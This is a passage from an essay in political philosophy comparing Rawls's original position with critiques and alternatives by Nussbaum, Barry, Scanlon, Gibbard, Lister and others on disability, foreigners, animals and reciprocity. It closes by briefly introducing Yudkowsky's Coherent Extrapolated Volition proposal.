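The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum was less satisfied. *Beyond the Social Contract* (Nussbaum, 2003) contains the first version of the argument of her book *Frontiers of Justice* (2006). One of her examples is Sesha, a woman in her late twenties who loves music and affection but will never walk, talk or read, and who needs others to wash, dress and feed her. Rawls assumed that citizens are "fully cooperating members of society over a complete life", and the parties know that their strength and intelligence fall within the normal range. He left severe disabilities, and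 even temporary ones, to the legislative stage, after the parties have settled the basic principles.

Nussbaum traced the problem to three separate parts of the theory:

- Rawls kept Hume's assumption of rough equality and the idea of a contract for mutual advantage, which give people no reason to seek terms with someone whose care costs more than she produces.
- He took from Kant a conception of the person centred on moral and prudential reasoning, which fits Sesha badly.
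- He measured how well off people are mainly by income and wealth, so two people with equal incomes count as equally well off even if one of them has to spend most of hers on care.

Only the first of these concerns mutual gain, and even there the parties' self-interest alone does not leave anyone out. Suppose everyone has 30 units and one person in twenty needs care costing 20. Without a shared scheme, that person has 10 left for everything else. If everyone pays 1 unit, the scheme covers the care and everyone has 29. Parties who might turn out to need the care will agree to this if they are at all cautious, though they have no concern for one another. Parties who know they are all within the normal range would get nothing for their 1 unit.

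The exclusion therefore depends on two assumptions. Rawls tells the parties that they will not be severely disabled, and because they are mutually disinterested, they have no other reason to consider people who are. He could drop either assumption. Kinder parties might provide for Sesha even if they knew they could not be her, but then he would again have to say how kind they are. It seems simpler to extend the veil so that the parties don't know whether they will be severely disabled, but Nussbaum thought Rawls could not do this because his attachment to the contract tradition still affected whom he admitted at the start.

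Rawls's more modest reason was that a theory should solve the basic case before turning to harder ones. That is often a good method, but it is risky here for the reason Buchanan gives. When the parties choose the basic institutions, they help determine who will be able to take part, and a later legislature can do little more than compensate those who cannot. Rawls did not claim that extending the theory to the harder cases would succeed. *Citizenship ability and contribution* quotes his later remark that if it fails, we may have to ask whether the theory should be rejected "rather than supplemented by some other conception".

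The American philosopher Samuel Freeman defended Rawls in a review of Nussbaum's book. Lister (2010) reports in *Justice and Reciprocity* that Freeman repeated Rawls's distinction between the parties' motives and citizens' motives, and added that by mutual advantage Rawls always meant a benefit measured from a fair starting point. Rawls had written in 1963 that we owe justice to those capable of a sense of justice, which includes many people who will never produce as much as they consume. In *A Theory of Justice*, he said that having the moral capacities is sufficient for a claim to justice, but did not say that it is necessary.

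This is a good answer for someone who reasons as well as anyone but needs expensive care. It establishes that she has a claim to justice, but not how large a share of resources she should get. To work out the share, Freeman turned to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who asked how much insurance people would buy against disability if they did not know their own risk. Simply adding disability to the difference principle might require a society to spend almost everything it has on tiny improvements for one person, and the insurance approach avoids this. For Sesha, Freeman's reply allows for a claim to justice but does not establish one. If the moral capacities are not necessary for such a claim, some other feature must give her one, and Rawls did not say what it is.

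The political philosopher Jonathan Quong offered a different defence in *Contractualism, reciprocity, and egalitarian justice* (2007). He argued that the claims of severely disabled people rest on a natural duty to aid, which people owe one another before they share any institutions. Lister explains that, on Quong's view, the state may enforce this duty when meeting it takes the joint effort of many people. Sesha would then have an enforceable claim to care whether or not she contributes anything.

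Quong's reply secures help for Sesha, but on different terms from everyone else's. A duty to aid applies to people in distress and may require nothing more once they are comfortable, whereas the difference principle entitles the least advantaged to gain as their society grows richer. Lister objected that without the duty to aid, people in Sesha's position would have no claim to any share. He preferred to distinguish people who cannot reciprocate from those who are unwilling to.

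Nussbaum wanted to start from a richer account of human motives, in which other people's good is part of one's own. She took the growing inclusion of disabled people as evidence that people pursue justice for its own sake. Rawls could accept this evidence, since he assumed that citizens have a sense of justice. It counts against a theory in which citizens themselves act for gain, so it is a bigger problem for Gauthier than for Rawls.

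### Foreigners

Rawls used a second original position for relations between countries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further Topics on the Original Position* explains that in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) the parties represent whole societies, which he called peoples. Each people has the same number of representatives, regardless of population, and the representatives do not know their people's size, wealth or natural resources. They agree that peoples should respect one another's independence, honour human rights and help those too burdened to sustain decent institutions, but they do not adopt a global difference principle.

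Many critics wanted Rawls to represent every individual in the world. A party who might turn out to be a landless labourer in the poorest country would care about global inequality for the same reason that a party in the first original position cares about inequality at home. Nussbaum quotes United Nations figures that put the richest country's income at about 3 times the poorest country's in 1820 and 72 times in 1992.

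Membership is only part of the explanation, because Rawls also changed the motive. The representatives of peoples want to keep their own societies just, rather than to get as much wealth as they can. A representative who might speak for a poor country would therefore ask for enough help to build just institutions and could stop there. So in this case the absence of ordinary self-interest makes the result less egalitarian. Rawls's defenders say he had an independent reason for the difference, since he thought distributive justice depends on shared political institutions, which the world as a whole lacks. If they are right, foreigners get less because of Rawls's view about institutions, and their inability to offer mutual gain has little to do with it.

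### Animals

Barry thought that Hume's circumstances of justice explain much about how people have behaved, including the slaughter of defeated enemies and the treatment of animals. But he found mutual advantage hopeless as a theory of what is right in these cases. We can train a dog to obey rules, but it does not obey them in exchange for our good behaviour, so a theory built on mutually beneficial restraint cannot give us a direct duty not to hurt the dog.

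The original position could include animals, as *Why Not Noah's Ark?* suggests in its title. Barry imagined the parties negotiating on board the ark without knowing their own species. He thought this hardly more far-fetched than a meeting of everyone who will ever live. The legal philosopher David Richards had developed a contract theory of that kind, with future generations among the parties, but he left animals out. To protect animals, he relied on the parties' knowledge that people generally sympathize with them. Barry replied that this sympathy varies greatly and goes mainly to pets, while most of the suffering occurs in farming and research, where people cause it in pursuit of profit or publications. Richards's parties, like Rawls's heads of families, protect outsiders only to the extent that someone happens to care about them.

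Richards also argued that animals lack the capacity for choice, yet he included people with severe mental disabilities because a party might turn out to be one of them. Rawls faced a similar difficulty with infants, whom he included because they have the potential for a sense of justice. Barry asked why a monkey or a dog cannot have a representative if a day-old baby can. Infants do differ from animals in having this potential, but Sesha may not have it, so it does not separate all humans from other animals.

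Rawls placed animals outside the theory of justice but said that we owe them compassion and humanity. Barry found this fairly reasonable, and better than Rawls's treatment of future people. Oddly, he noted, the two positions together imply that if the living cared nothing for their remote successors, their main reason not to poison the planet would be that the pollution would also hurt animals.

Still, Barry doubted that we would learn much from the ark. If we accept that bears suffer when people bait them, we already have a reason to condemn bear-baiting. Asking what I would want if I were a bear only adds a puzzle about whether a bear could be me. He agreed with the philosopher Peter Singer that we can draw far-reaching conclusions about farming and experiments without comparing suffering precisely across species, because giving animals' interests almost any weight is enough. Harder cases,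 such as a painful experiment that might lead to a cure for a serious disease, do require a comparison. A self-interested party on the ark would have to make the same comparison, and she would know no more than we do about how bad the experiment is for a mouse.

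## Can a fair agreement be modelled without self-interested parties?

Barry took his alternative to Rawls's parties from Scanlon's article *Contractualism and Utilitarianism* (1982). Scanlon imagined people who know who they are and what they stand to lose, and who want to find principles that nobody else with the same aim could reasonably reject. On this view, which he called contractualism, an act is wrong if such principles would forbid it.

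### What counts as a reasonable rejection

The imagined agreement has to be informed and unforced. Informed people do not rely on superstition or on false beliefs about the consequences of their actions. An agreement is forced if someone accepts it under threat or because others can hold out longer than she can. Requiring the agreement to be unforced therefore rules out the advantage that Matthew had over Luke.

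What is reasonable depends on the aim of reaching agreement. Someone who shares that aim cannot reasonably refuse a burden when every alternative would put a much heavier one on somebody else. Scanlon asked what people could reasonably reject, rather than what they could reasonably accept, because some people are unusually self-sacrificing. They might reasonably accept severe hardship for the good of others, but they could just as reasonably refuse it. Horton (1996), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Impartial*, notes that Barry used the two wordings interchangeably. Scanlon's is safer, since people who have learned to expect little may accept terms they have good reason to refuse.

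Scanlon's parties start out mutually disinterested, like Rawls's. He adds only the desire for principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and he distinguishes this desire from benevolence. A party may care nothing about a stranger's welfare and still want to be able to justify her conduct to that stranger.

Scanlon illustrated the motive with his reaction to Peter Singer's article on famine. He thought about how much good he could do, but was also overwhelmed by the thought that it would be wrong not to help when helping would require so little of him. Sympathy explains the first thought, and he offered contractualism to explain the second. He believed that people acquire the motive through moral education and that most have it quite strongly, because they make heavy sacrifices to avoid admitting that their actions or institutions are unjustifiable. That evidence is ambiguous, since such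 people may care more about seeming justified than about being justified. Scanlon himself thought that self-interest and self-deception easily deflect the motive.

### Why Scanlon thought the veil was a mistake

Scanlon traced Harsanyi's argument for average utility back to the idea that moral principles must be acceptable to everyone. Rawls had objected only to Harsanyi's assumption that the chooser has an equal chance of being anyone in society. Scanlon thought the mistake came earlier, in moving from what everyone could accept to what a self-interested person would choose, and that Rawls had made it too.

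If I have established that nobody could reasonably reject a principle, I can say, even behind a veil, that I would have reason to accept it whoever I turned out to be. I would then choose the principle because each person has reason to accept it. Harsanyi and Rawls reverse this explanation. They count a principle as acceptable to everyone because a single self-interested person would choose it without knowing her place. She regards every life in the society as one she might have, so she may accept a rule that gives Luke no evenings.

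Scanlon still thought that imagining oneself behind a veil could help correct for bias, as could Rawls's idea of designing a society in which one's enemy will assign one's place. He also thought that most of Rawls's arguments work at least as well without self-interested choice. For instance, people who could hardly bear their position under average utility can say so themselves.

Rawls considered parties with full information, but he expected them to agree unanimously on "only a few rather obvious cases". Scanlon expected less of moral argument. He also doubted that the veil made Rawls's theory much more precise, because Rawls applied the difference principle only to major inequalities in basic institutions. To decide where the principle applies, we still have to compare what different people would lose.

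### Testing a rule

In this example, a power station serves a town of 100 people, five of whom live downwind. A proposed rule would let the station run without a filter, which would keep electricity cheap. In the first version, the fumes damage the five people's health, while in the second, the fumes only smell bad and the filter costs much more. The numbers measure how well each person's life goes.

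| | Harmful fumes | Unpleasant fumes |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 95 people at 62, 5 at 30 | 95 people at 80, 5 at 58 |
| Filter | Everyone at 60 | Everyone at 60 |
| Equal-chance chooser | No filter | No filter |
| Maximin | Filter | Filter |
| Comparing complaints | Filter | Probably no filter |

To apply Scanlon's test to the harmful fumes, we begin with the people who would do worst under the proposed rule. A downwind resident can object that she would lose 30. We then compare her complaint with that of any one of the other 95 people, who would each lose 2 if a filter were installed. We do not add up the 95 smaller losses, because nobody suffers the total. Finally, we look for other rules, such as rehousing the five residents, that might spare them with smaller losses for everyone else. If there are none, the resident can reasonably reject the proposed rule.

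She is objecting to the rule rather than to one night's smoke. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, explains that a single act may do almost no harm, while a principle permitting it exposes the same person to thousands of them. People also have reason to want assurance that others will not treat them in certain ways, and no single act can give or destroy that assurance.

A self-interested chooser with an equal chance of being each person faces a 5 per cent risk of losing 30 and a 95 per cent chance of gaining 2. She expects 60.4 without the filter and 60 with it, so she accepts the rule. A chooser who follows maximin rejects it. She also rejects it when the fumes are merely unpleasant, even though each of the others would then lose 20 so that five people could gain 2. Scanlon held that a complaint weakens as the gain shrinks relative to what others must give up for it. His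 test can therefore protect people from severe losses without always favouring whoever has least.

Comparing people one at a time has problems. If one person would lose 30 under a rule and a thousand others would each lose 25 under the only alternative, the comparison favours the one person. Many people would prefer the equal-chance chooser's answer. In 1982 Scanlon left open how totals might count. The test may also be very demanding. The philosopher Elizabeth Ashford argued that it would require enormous sacrifices from the rich, because almost anything they give up matters less than what people in severe need would gain. Scanlon now treats this as a serious problem for his theory.

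### How Barry used the test

Barry took up the idea in *Theories of Justice*, which includes a section called "Original Positions without Self-Interest". Scanlon had proposed a theory of moral right and wrong, but Barry wanted a theory only of the rules of a just society.

Cross explains that Barry dropped the veil because he thought people cannot really agree to anything unless they know their own circumstances, abilities and interests. A single chooser behind the veil might accept an arrangement that benefits 95 per cent of people at the expense of the other 5 per cent. If people know their positions, those who would lose from the arrangement can object to it.

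Barry built the test on three premises about equality. Human beings are morally equal, inequalities in rights and resources must be justifiable to whoever gets least, and telling someone who does badly that others do very well is no justification. He added that nobody can be certain enough about the good life to impose a view of it on others. A believer may therefore remain convinced of her religion, but she cannot expect others to accept a state church on the ground that her faith is true. Barry derived equal religious and sexual freedom from this reasoning and left most legislation to fair democratic procedures.

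Barry required a theory's motive to support its rules, so he had to show that people really do want fair agreement. Caney (1996), in *Impartiality and Liberal Neutrality*, quotes him on the "virtually unanimous concurrence of the human race" in wanting to defend actions by something other than an appeal to power. Barry's parties may not oppose a rule simply because it is against their interests. They can ask others to weigh the burdens it places on them, but they must also be willing to weigh the burdens on others.

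The evidence supports a weaker motive than the one Barry needed. An emperor who claims that God chose him is defending his rule by something other than power, but he is not looking for terms his subjects could not reasonably reject. Horton doubted that the motive Barry needed was already widespread, and asked why it should outweigh people's other moral commitments. Barry thought it would work better in some places than in others. He described "circumstances of impartiality", such as equal power and good information, in which actual agreements are more likely to be just. He thought the most important of them was a willingness to accept reasonable objections from anyone.

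The test also offers some protection to people who cannot bargain or contribute. Kymlicka asked what it could mean to want an agreement with infants or with people who do not yet exist. Scanlon answered that a trustee can object on someone's behalf. For this to make sense, the being's life must be able to go better or worse in ways we can compare with our own, and there must be something it is like to be that being. This excludes tomato plants but seems to include any animal that can feel pain. Scanlon thought it extremely implausible to exclude those who cannot return a benefit. Sesha would therefore have a claim on the same basis as anyone else, although the trustee would still have to judge how her burdens compare with other people's.

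### What "reasonable" has to do

According to the philosopher Richard Arneson, Barry's test amounts only to the claim that we should follow the moral rules best supported by moral reasons. If so, we cannot use it to work out which rules those are.

The example of the unpleasant fumes shows that two people can apply the same test to the same facts and reach opposite answers. Scanlon would probably let the town do without the filter. But de Jasay, a hostile critic, reports in *Justice as Something Else* (1996) that by 1994 Barry held that the worst placed can reasonably object to any rule that leaves them with less than others. On that reading, the five residents could insist on the filter. De Jasay complained that "reasonable" would have to be as exact as a temperature in degrees, but is only about as exact as "nice weather".

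Barry replied that he simply attributed a common standard of reasonableness to the parties. Cross finds this reply unhelpful by itself but thinks Barry's premises give the standard some content. They do in the case of the state church, because they stop a believer from relying on the truth of her religion. They give it less content in the case of the fumes, where everyone in the town might accept that all its residents are equals and still disagree about whether a gain of 2 for the worst off justifies a loss of 20 for others.

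Matt Matravers raised a different objection in *What's 'Wrong' in Contractualism?* (1996), that Barry's premises beg the question against people who do not believe in equality. He imagines an Aztec whose religion commands human sacrifice. Barry would say that harming the victim is wrong, but this judgement does not come from the contract and needs its own justification. Matravers also takes a point from the philosopher John Charvet, who observed that a rule of giving to each according to bargaining power applies to everyone impartially. Barry therefore needs equality as well as impartiality to exclude it.

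Barry accepted that his aim was to show what follows from fundamental equality. Every theory has to assume something, and many people who profess equality have not worked out its consequences. But starting from equality limits his case against Gauthier, who never promised to treat people with unequal bargaining power as equals.

### Whether the agreement does any work

If the premises about equality support the conclusions, the contract may be unnecessary. The political theorist Albert Weale called it an "unnecessary theoretical epicycle", after the extra circles that ancient astronomers added to their models. He thought a contract should produce something surprising, as if a black-and-white broadcast had come out in colour. Barry claimed only that the contract helps us to organize our thinking. In *Contractual Justice* (1996), a reply to his critics, he also accepted that just rules and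 rules nobody could reasonably reject are equivalent, but he did not claim that the second idea justifies the first.

This concedes much of Weale's point, but the method can still help us reason. Scanlon applies it to promises. Everyone has reason to want to be able to rely on promises, which would be worthless if people could break them whenever doing so would help somebody slightly more. But if promises allowed no exceptions, someone in desperate need could reasonably object. The right principle lies somewhere in between. This conclusion is unsurprising, but the reasoning explains why we cannot settle the matter just by comparing the benefits of keeping and breaking one particular promise.

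The political theorist David Miller doubted that Barry's parties make an agreement at all. In *Recent Theories of Social Justice* (1991), he contrasts agreeing that a bird had orange tail feathers with agreeing to meet at a restaurant. In the first case, people's judgements happen to coincide, while in the second, the agreement changes what they do. Barry's parties agree only in the first sense. This is awkward for Barry, because he had rejected the veil of ignorance for making real agreement impossible.

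Scanlon now somewhat regrets the name "contractualism" for a similar reason. He thinks morality rests on individuals' reasons for accepting or rejecting principles, and that the name wrongly suggests it rests on an agreement. Barry could say the same of justice without giving up the requirement to justify a rule to each person separately. That requirement protects the five people downwind, and it does not depend on a contract.

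Barry had accused Rawls of assuming justice at the start, and Barry's own critics made the same objection to the new test. De Jasay argued that the word "unforced" contains a hidden norm of equal bargaining power, so that Scanlon and Barry derive unrejectable terms from justice rather than the reverse. In *Reasonable Agreement*, a thesis that Barry supervised, Bufacchi (1994) also found Scanlon's argument prone to circularity because Scanlon left "reasonable" undefined. Barry admitted bringing moral ideas into the test and said he was "not in the least embarrassed" about it.

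An argument can have a moral premise without being circular, but it would be circular if people could reject a rule as unjust. In his Times Higher Education review of *Justice as Impartiality*, Andrew Williams writes that contractualists try to avoid this by requiring each person to cite the rule's effects on her own interests. With this requirement, contractualists may have to permit wrongs that harm no one in particular. The downwind resident meets the requirement because she objects to losing 30, without needing to call the loss unfair.

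Barry does not always keep to this requirement. Williams points out that Barry seems to defend majority rule as "intrinsically fair" instead of showing that nobody could reasonably reject it. And if the worst off can reject any inequality, they are relying on a claim to equal treatment as well as on the burdens they bear. In such cases Barry assumes much of what Rawls tried to derive from self-interest, but he does so openly, so critics can see which premise to dispute.

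## Is reciprocity a third view that answers Barry?

The philosopher Allan Gibbard thought that Barry had overlooked a motive between self-interest and strict impartiality. In "Constructing Justice" (1991), a response to *Theories of Justice*, he described people who pursue their own aims but are committed on principle to treating well those who treat them well. As Lister explains, Gibbard attributed this view to Rawls. If Gibbard was right, Rawls held a third theory, based on reciprocity, rather than a mixture of two incompatible ones.

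The exchange of promises between Claudia and Laura shows how Gibbard's motive works. If both keep their promises, each gets 2, and if both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, she gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose they will meet only once, and each must act without knowing what the other will do. Suppose too that Laura has Gibbard's motive, so she values exploiting a faithful partner at *3 − g* instead of 3. If Claudia keeps her promise with probability *p*, Laura expects *2p* from keeping her own and *(3 − g)p + (1 − p)* from breaking it. She prefers to keep it if *p* is greater than *1/g*. When *g* is 2, she will keep her promise if she thinks Claudia is more likely than not to do the same.

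A purely self-interested person, for whom *g* is zero, breaks her promise however much she trusts Claudia. Someone who minded breaking any promise, even to a cheat, would keep hers whatever she expected Claudia to do, if she minded by more than 1. Laura differs from both because her good conduct depends on what she expects from Claudia, but she doesn't need to profit from it.

In 1971 Rawls described citizens in much the same way. He thought that, even among people with a sense of justice, "each person's willingness to contribute is contingent upon the contribution of others". Lister compares their position to a stag hunt, a game in which every hunter prefers to stay at his post if the others stay at theirs. People who want to share fairly may still fail to do so if they doubt one another or disagree about what counts as fair. Even if nobody wants to cheat, they need public rules to settle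 what is fair and some threat of enforcement to reassure them.

Gauthier's constrained maximizer would also keep her promise if she expected Claudia to keep hers. But she adopted that disposition because it benefits her, so she has no reason to extend it to people who can never help or harm her. Gibbard's motive has no such limit built in, although Barry thought it led to a similar result.

### Equality as the starting point

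In *Political Liberalism* (1993, expanded edition 2005), Rawls agreed with Gibbard in a footnote. He placed reciprocity between impartiality, which he described as being moved by the general good, and mutual advantage, under which everyone gains compared with their situation "as things are". According to *Reciprocity* (2015), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, everyone who cooperates on terms of reciprocity must also benefit, but their benefit is measured against equality.

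Whether a rule is mutually advantageous depends on the benchmark. The landowners have 12 each and the tenants 4 under the old rule, and all would have 7 under the new one. The new rule is not mutually advantageous compared with the present, because every landowner loses 5. If the benchmark is an equal division at 7, the old rule is not mutually advantageous, because it leaves every tenant 3 worse off. Rawls accepted that people with large holdings might lose heavily if an unjust society became a just one.

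The benchmark therefore separates reciprocity from the view that Barry attacked as mutual advantage. How reciprocity differs from impartiality is less clear. *Advantage, mutual vs. reciprocal* (2015), another entry in the *Lexicon*, describes Rawls's citizens as people who want to advance their own good but acknowledge the reasonable claims of others, and who need not extract everything they could by bargaining. This description would also fit the people in Barry's own theory. Rawls made room for a third view partly by describing impartiality as a kind of altruism, but Barry's version of impartiality was not altruistic.

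### The rational and the reasonable

Rawls also later gave a new account of how the two kinds of reasoning fit together. People are rational, in his terms, when they choose and pursue their own ends intelligently. They are reasonable when they are ready to propose fair terms of cooperation and to keep them, provided others will too. Citizens are both, but the parties in the original position are only rational. The conditions under which the parties choose, such as the veil of ignorance, represent what is reasonable. Rawls did not think anyone could derive the reasonable from the rational.

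This was a change from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where Rawls called the theory of justice a part, perhaps the most significant part, of the theory of rational choice. In his review, *Justice, Fairness and Rationality*, Joel Feinberg called the book "unremittingly rationalistic" and quoted Rawls's hope for "a kind of moral geometry". Rawls withdrew the claim about rational choice in a footnote to a 1985 article, explaining that he should have said his theory uses an account of rational choice within reasonable conditions.

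Gauthier welcomed the correction, writing in *Morality, Rational Choice, and Semantic Representation* (1988) that Rawls now understood his own theory much better than he had in *A Theory of Justice*. Gauthier had already argued that Rawls never showed that principles of justice are principles of rational choice, and had set out to show it himself.

So the mixture Barry complained of in 1989 was by then a deliberate design, and Rawls had withdrawn the sentence that best supported Barry's reading in 1985. Barry could reply that the sentence accurately described how the 1971 argument was supposed to work. The design also does not answer his more specific objection, that rational parties behind a veil would choose average utility. Calling the further conditions that prevent this "reasonable" does not explain why a fair-minded person should accept them.

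In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), Rawls relied less on the parties' caution to defend the difference principle against its closest rival, restricted utility. Restricted utility seeks the highest average income and wealth that leaves nobody below a suitable minimum. Rawls argued that the difference principle expresses reciprocity and that restricted utility does not.

### Whether reciprocity supports the difference principle

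Michael Otsuka (2025) argues in a draft paper, *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, that Rawls's defence fails. Rawls pictured society moving away from equality in small steps as it cuts taxes on high earners. At first everyone gains. Eventually society reaches the arrangement that is best for the less advantaged group, and any further cut helps the more advantaged at the expense of the less advantaged. Rawls thought reciprocity required people to stop there.

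The earlier example of talented and untalented workers shows the problem with this. The difference principle selects arrangement D2 over the much more unequal arrangement E, but restricted utility selects E if the groups are the same size and the social minimum is no higher than 11.

| Change | Untalented | Talented |
|---|---|---|
| Equality to D2 | 10 to 12 | 10 to 20 |
| D2 to E | 12 to 11 | 20 to 40 |
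| Equality to E | 10 to 11 | 10 to 40 |
| E to D2 | 11 to 12 | 40 to 20 |

If society goes to D2 first, the untalented lose 1 when it moves on to E. Society could instead go straight from equality to E, and both groups would gain. If it then moved from E to D2, the talented would lose 20. Otsuka points out that these arrangements differ only in their tax rates, and that nobody has to consider the higher rates before the lower ones. Rawls had good reason to start from equality, but he gave no reason for considering the other arrangements in a particular order.

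Rawls also stated the requirement without the journey, as a rule that the better off must not be better off to the detriment of the worse off. E breaks this rule, because the untalented would have more under D2. According to Otsuka, the rule singles out the difference principle as long as the same people are worst off under every arrangement, but it faces serious difficulty when they are not. Ann and Bob are such a case, and neither set of institutions open to them satisfies the rule. The difference principle favours the institutions that give Bob 20 at the expense of Ann, who has 12 but could have had 18. The alternative gives Ann her 18 at the expense of Bob, who then has only 11.

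Otsuka still defends reciprocity, but in a more personal version, in which it matters whether particular people are better or worse off than they could have been. He argues that this version can justify the difference principle to each person. Any such argument has to explain why a loss of 1 to someone who would have 12 matters more than a loss of 20 to someone who would have 40. Starting from equality helps, since the talented person has already gained much more than the untalented one. But the explanation must give some priority to the claims of people who have less, and agreeing that everyone should benefit does not establish that priority.

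### Self-interest among just citizens

S. A. Lloyd's *Reciprocity, Self-interest, and Citizen Virtue in Justice as Fairness* (2025) uses reciprocity to defend a large role for self-interest in a just society. It responds to Cohen, who held that talented people committed to the difference principle would not insist on extra pay. Lloyd replies that Rawls called the principle "a principle of mutual benefit", so the people who produce the benefits must gain as well. On her reading, the principle does not simply tell people to do as much as possible for the worst off.

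One of Lloyd's examples is Zelda, a nightclub singer. The waiters and restroom attendants earn larger tips on the nights she performs, so they would gain if she worked more shifts. If the extra wages only covered her childcare for those shifts, she would gain nothing. Lloyd concludes that the difference principle, applied to people in this direct way, would require an incentive for Zelda as well as permit one.

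This conclusion depends on measuring Zelda's gain from her present position, as Rawls did when he defined mutual advantage. If we measure from an equal starting point instead, the talented can gain without any special incentive. In the arrangement Cohen preferred, both groups have 16, which is 6 more than each started with. If the extra work is a burden that these figures leave out, Zelda has a claim to compensation, but Cohen allowed for that.

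Lloyd's better argument does not depend on Zelda's gain. She thinks Rawls meant the difference principle to apply to social positions over time, not to comparisons between a particular singer and a particular waiter. One person's extra shift cannot make a society's basic institutions more or less just. A just citizen can therefore support fair institutions and still choose work for her own reasons. Those reasons need not be selfish, because Lloyd's sense of self-interest includes an interest in the survival of wild elephants.

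This is close to the combination Gibbard described, in which people pursue their own good within limits they accept on principle. It seems right about Zelda but is less convincing about a whole profession, whose members' combined choices may decide which tax rates a society can afford. Even one person's bargaining can look unjust. Lister takes an example from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, in which a job applicant belongs to the race that a racist employer prefers. Someone who accepts that natural and social luck should not determine people's shares could not use the employer's racism to bargain for higher pay than her colleagues. She still seems to have reason not to do so even if other applicants are doing it.

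### Returning like for like

Barry answered Gibbard in *Justice as Impartiality* (1995). According to Lister, his main objection was that a theory of reciprocity still rests on returning like for like, even if people value reciprocity for itself and measure it from a fair baseline. Barry concluded that such a theory "allows for the exclusion of those who cannot provide benefits for others". But *Reciprocity and the Case of Disability in Contractarian Theories of Justice* quotes his view that a theory of justice which tried to eliminate reciprocity would be "doomed from the start".

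The objection succeeds if treating someone well means producing something for her, but Gibbard's formula does not have to mean that. A person who respects others' rights, and would share with them if she had anything to share, treats them well even if her care costs more than she will ever earn. Lister builds his own view on this point, holding that duties to share fairly depend on a reasonable assurance that other people will reciprocate *if they are able*. This condition releases us from duties to people who are unwilling to do their part, but not to people who cannot contribute.

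Lister explains the reciprocity condition by arguing that distributive justice aims at a relationship in which people recognize one another as equals, which one person cannot create alone. A person who refuses to share when she could denies others that recognition, whereas someone who is too disabled to work does not. Another possible explanation is that fair dealing would be ruinous in a society of thieves, but in that case the size of the burden excuses us, and the thieves' failure to reciprocate matters only because it adds to the burden. A third is that one-sided sharing achieves nothing. An egalitarian who objects to all undeserved inequality will deny this, since giving money to a poor person who would never have shared her own still reduces inequality.

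Lister does not extend the reciprocity condition to every duty. We must not torture a torturer for some minor benefit, and we must rescue a drowning man at little cost to ourselves even if he would not have rescued us. These duties depend on what will happen to the victim, not on how his share compares with ours. According to New Books Network's summary, Lister's later book, *Justice and Reciprocity* (2024), similarly treats reciprocity as a limit on other duties but leaves some duties of justice unconditional.

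Although Lister defends Rawls, his distinction gives a less comfortable answer about foreigners than one might expect. In *Justice as Fairness and Reciprocity* (2011), he argues that we have no duty to share fairly across borders until institutions exist that can assure us of reciprocity, but that we have an unconditional duty to help create them. In his earlier paper, he argues that a rich country cannot excuse itself by pointing to other rich countries that refuse to share. Its duty depends instead on whether the poorer countries would share if the positions were reversed. That would be very hard to establish, and a rich country could easily persuade itself that they would not. The duty to help create institutions offers some protection against this, although Lister limits how much it can demand.

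Barry's objection still applies in a narrower form. Lister accepts that, on his account, we cannot owe justice to beings who are wholly incapable of mutual recognition, with a possible exception for those who will develop the capacity or once had it. He would set the threshold low, and he agrees with Nussbaum that people who cannot grasp abstract principles may still take part in complex forms of reciprocity. Sesha's affection for the people around her might count. If it does not, we would owe her humane treatment but not justice. Rawls avoided saying this, but Lister notes that he did so for a practical reason. Rawls thought that withholding justice on such grounds would put just institutions at too much risk.

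Lister does not regard the exclusion as a flaw. He thinks that extending justice to more people tends to weaken what we owe them, and he observes that Nussbaum, who included everyone, was willing to replace the difference principle with a generous social minimum. But one theorist's choice does not show that including everyone conflicts with keeping the difference principle. A theory could apply the difference principle among citizens who cooperate and also hold that Sesha has a claim of justice to care.

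### Whether it is really a third view

Nielsen thought that fair reciprocity is either too indeterminate to be useful or turns into mutual advantage, though he asserted this more than he argued for it. The landowner case counts against the claim that it turns into mutual advantage, because mutual advantage protects the landowners' 12 and reciprocity measured from equality does not. His claim about indeterminacy is stronger, since Otsuka's argument shows that people can agree on reciprocity, and on equality as its benchmark, and still disagree about whether to choose D2 or E.

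It may be more accurate to say that reciprocity turns into impartiality. In *A centralidade da reciprocidade em Rawls*, Moura and Cipriani (2026) argue that Barry and Nussbaum were wrong to find a theory of mutual advantage in Rawls. They rely on "Justice as Reciprocity", an essay that Rawls prepared for his teaching in 1959 and published in 1971. In it, he defined justice as the removal of arbitrary distinctions and a proper balance between competing claims within a shared practice. Moura and Cipriani think reciprocity connects the two parts of this definition, because a distinction is arbitrary if people cannot justify it to everyone in the practice, and a balance is proper if everyone can recognize the terms as legitimate. The requirement applies even to practices that nobody can opt out of, such as a system of property or slavery.

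The essay shows that Rawls did not borrow the idea of reciprocity from Gibbard to escape Barry's criticism. But Moura and Cipriani describe reciprocity as a demand for mutual justification among free and equal people, and Barry could have accepted nearly all of that. They also cite Freeman's distinction between reciprocity of advantage, which concerns who gains from cooperation, and reciprocity of justification, which concerns the reasons citizens can give one another. Barry's complaint about returning like for like applies only to reciprocity of advantage.

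Rawls's late work relied heavily on reciprocity of justification. In an essay in the expanded edition of *Political Liberalism*, he argued that citizens violate reciprocity if they settle basic political questions by appealing to the truth of their own religious or philosophical doctrines. Barry rejected a state church for much the same reason. On that question, Rawls's reciprocity is hard to distinguish from Barry's impartiality.

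An impartial theorist can even accept Lister's condition. Someone might reasonably reject a rule that required her to keep sharing with able people who would never share with her, and Barry's own test would then make the duty to share depend on reciprocity. The two views would still differ about Sesha. Under the impartial test, a trustee can object to a rule on Sesha's behalf, whatever she is able to recognize or return. Under Lister's account, one must first determine whether she can take part in a relationship between equals.

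## What motives does extrapolated volition give the people it idealizes?

Rawls, Gibbard and Scanlon each specified what the people in an imagined agreement want from one another. The American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to leave that to the people themselves. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that an AI far more capable than any human should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together". The AI would act only where the resulting wishes agree strongly enough. He called these wishes humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV.

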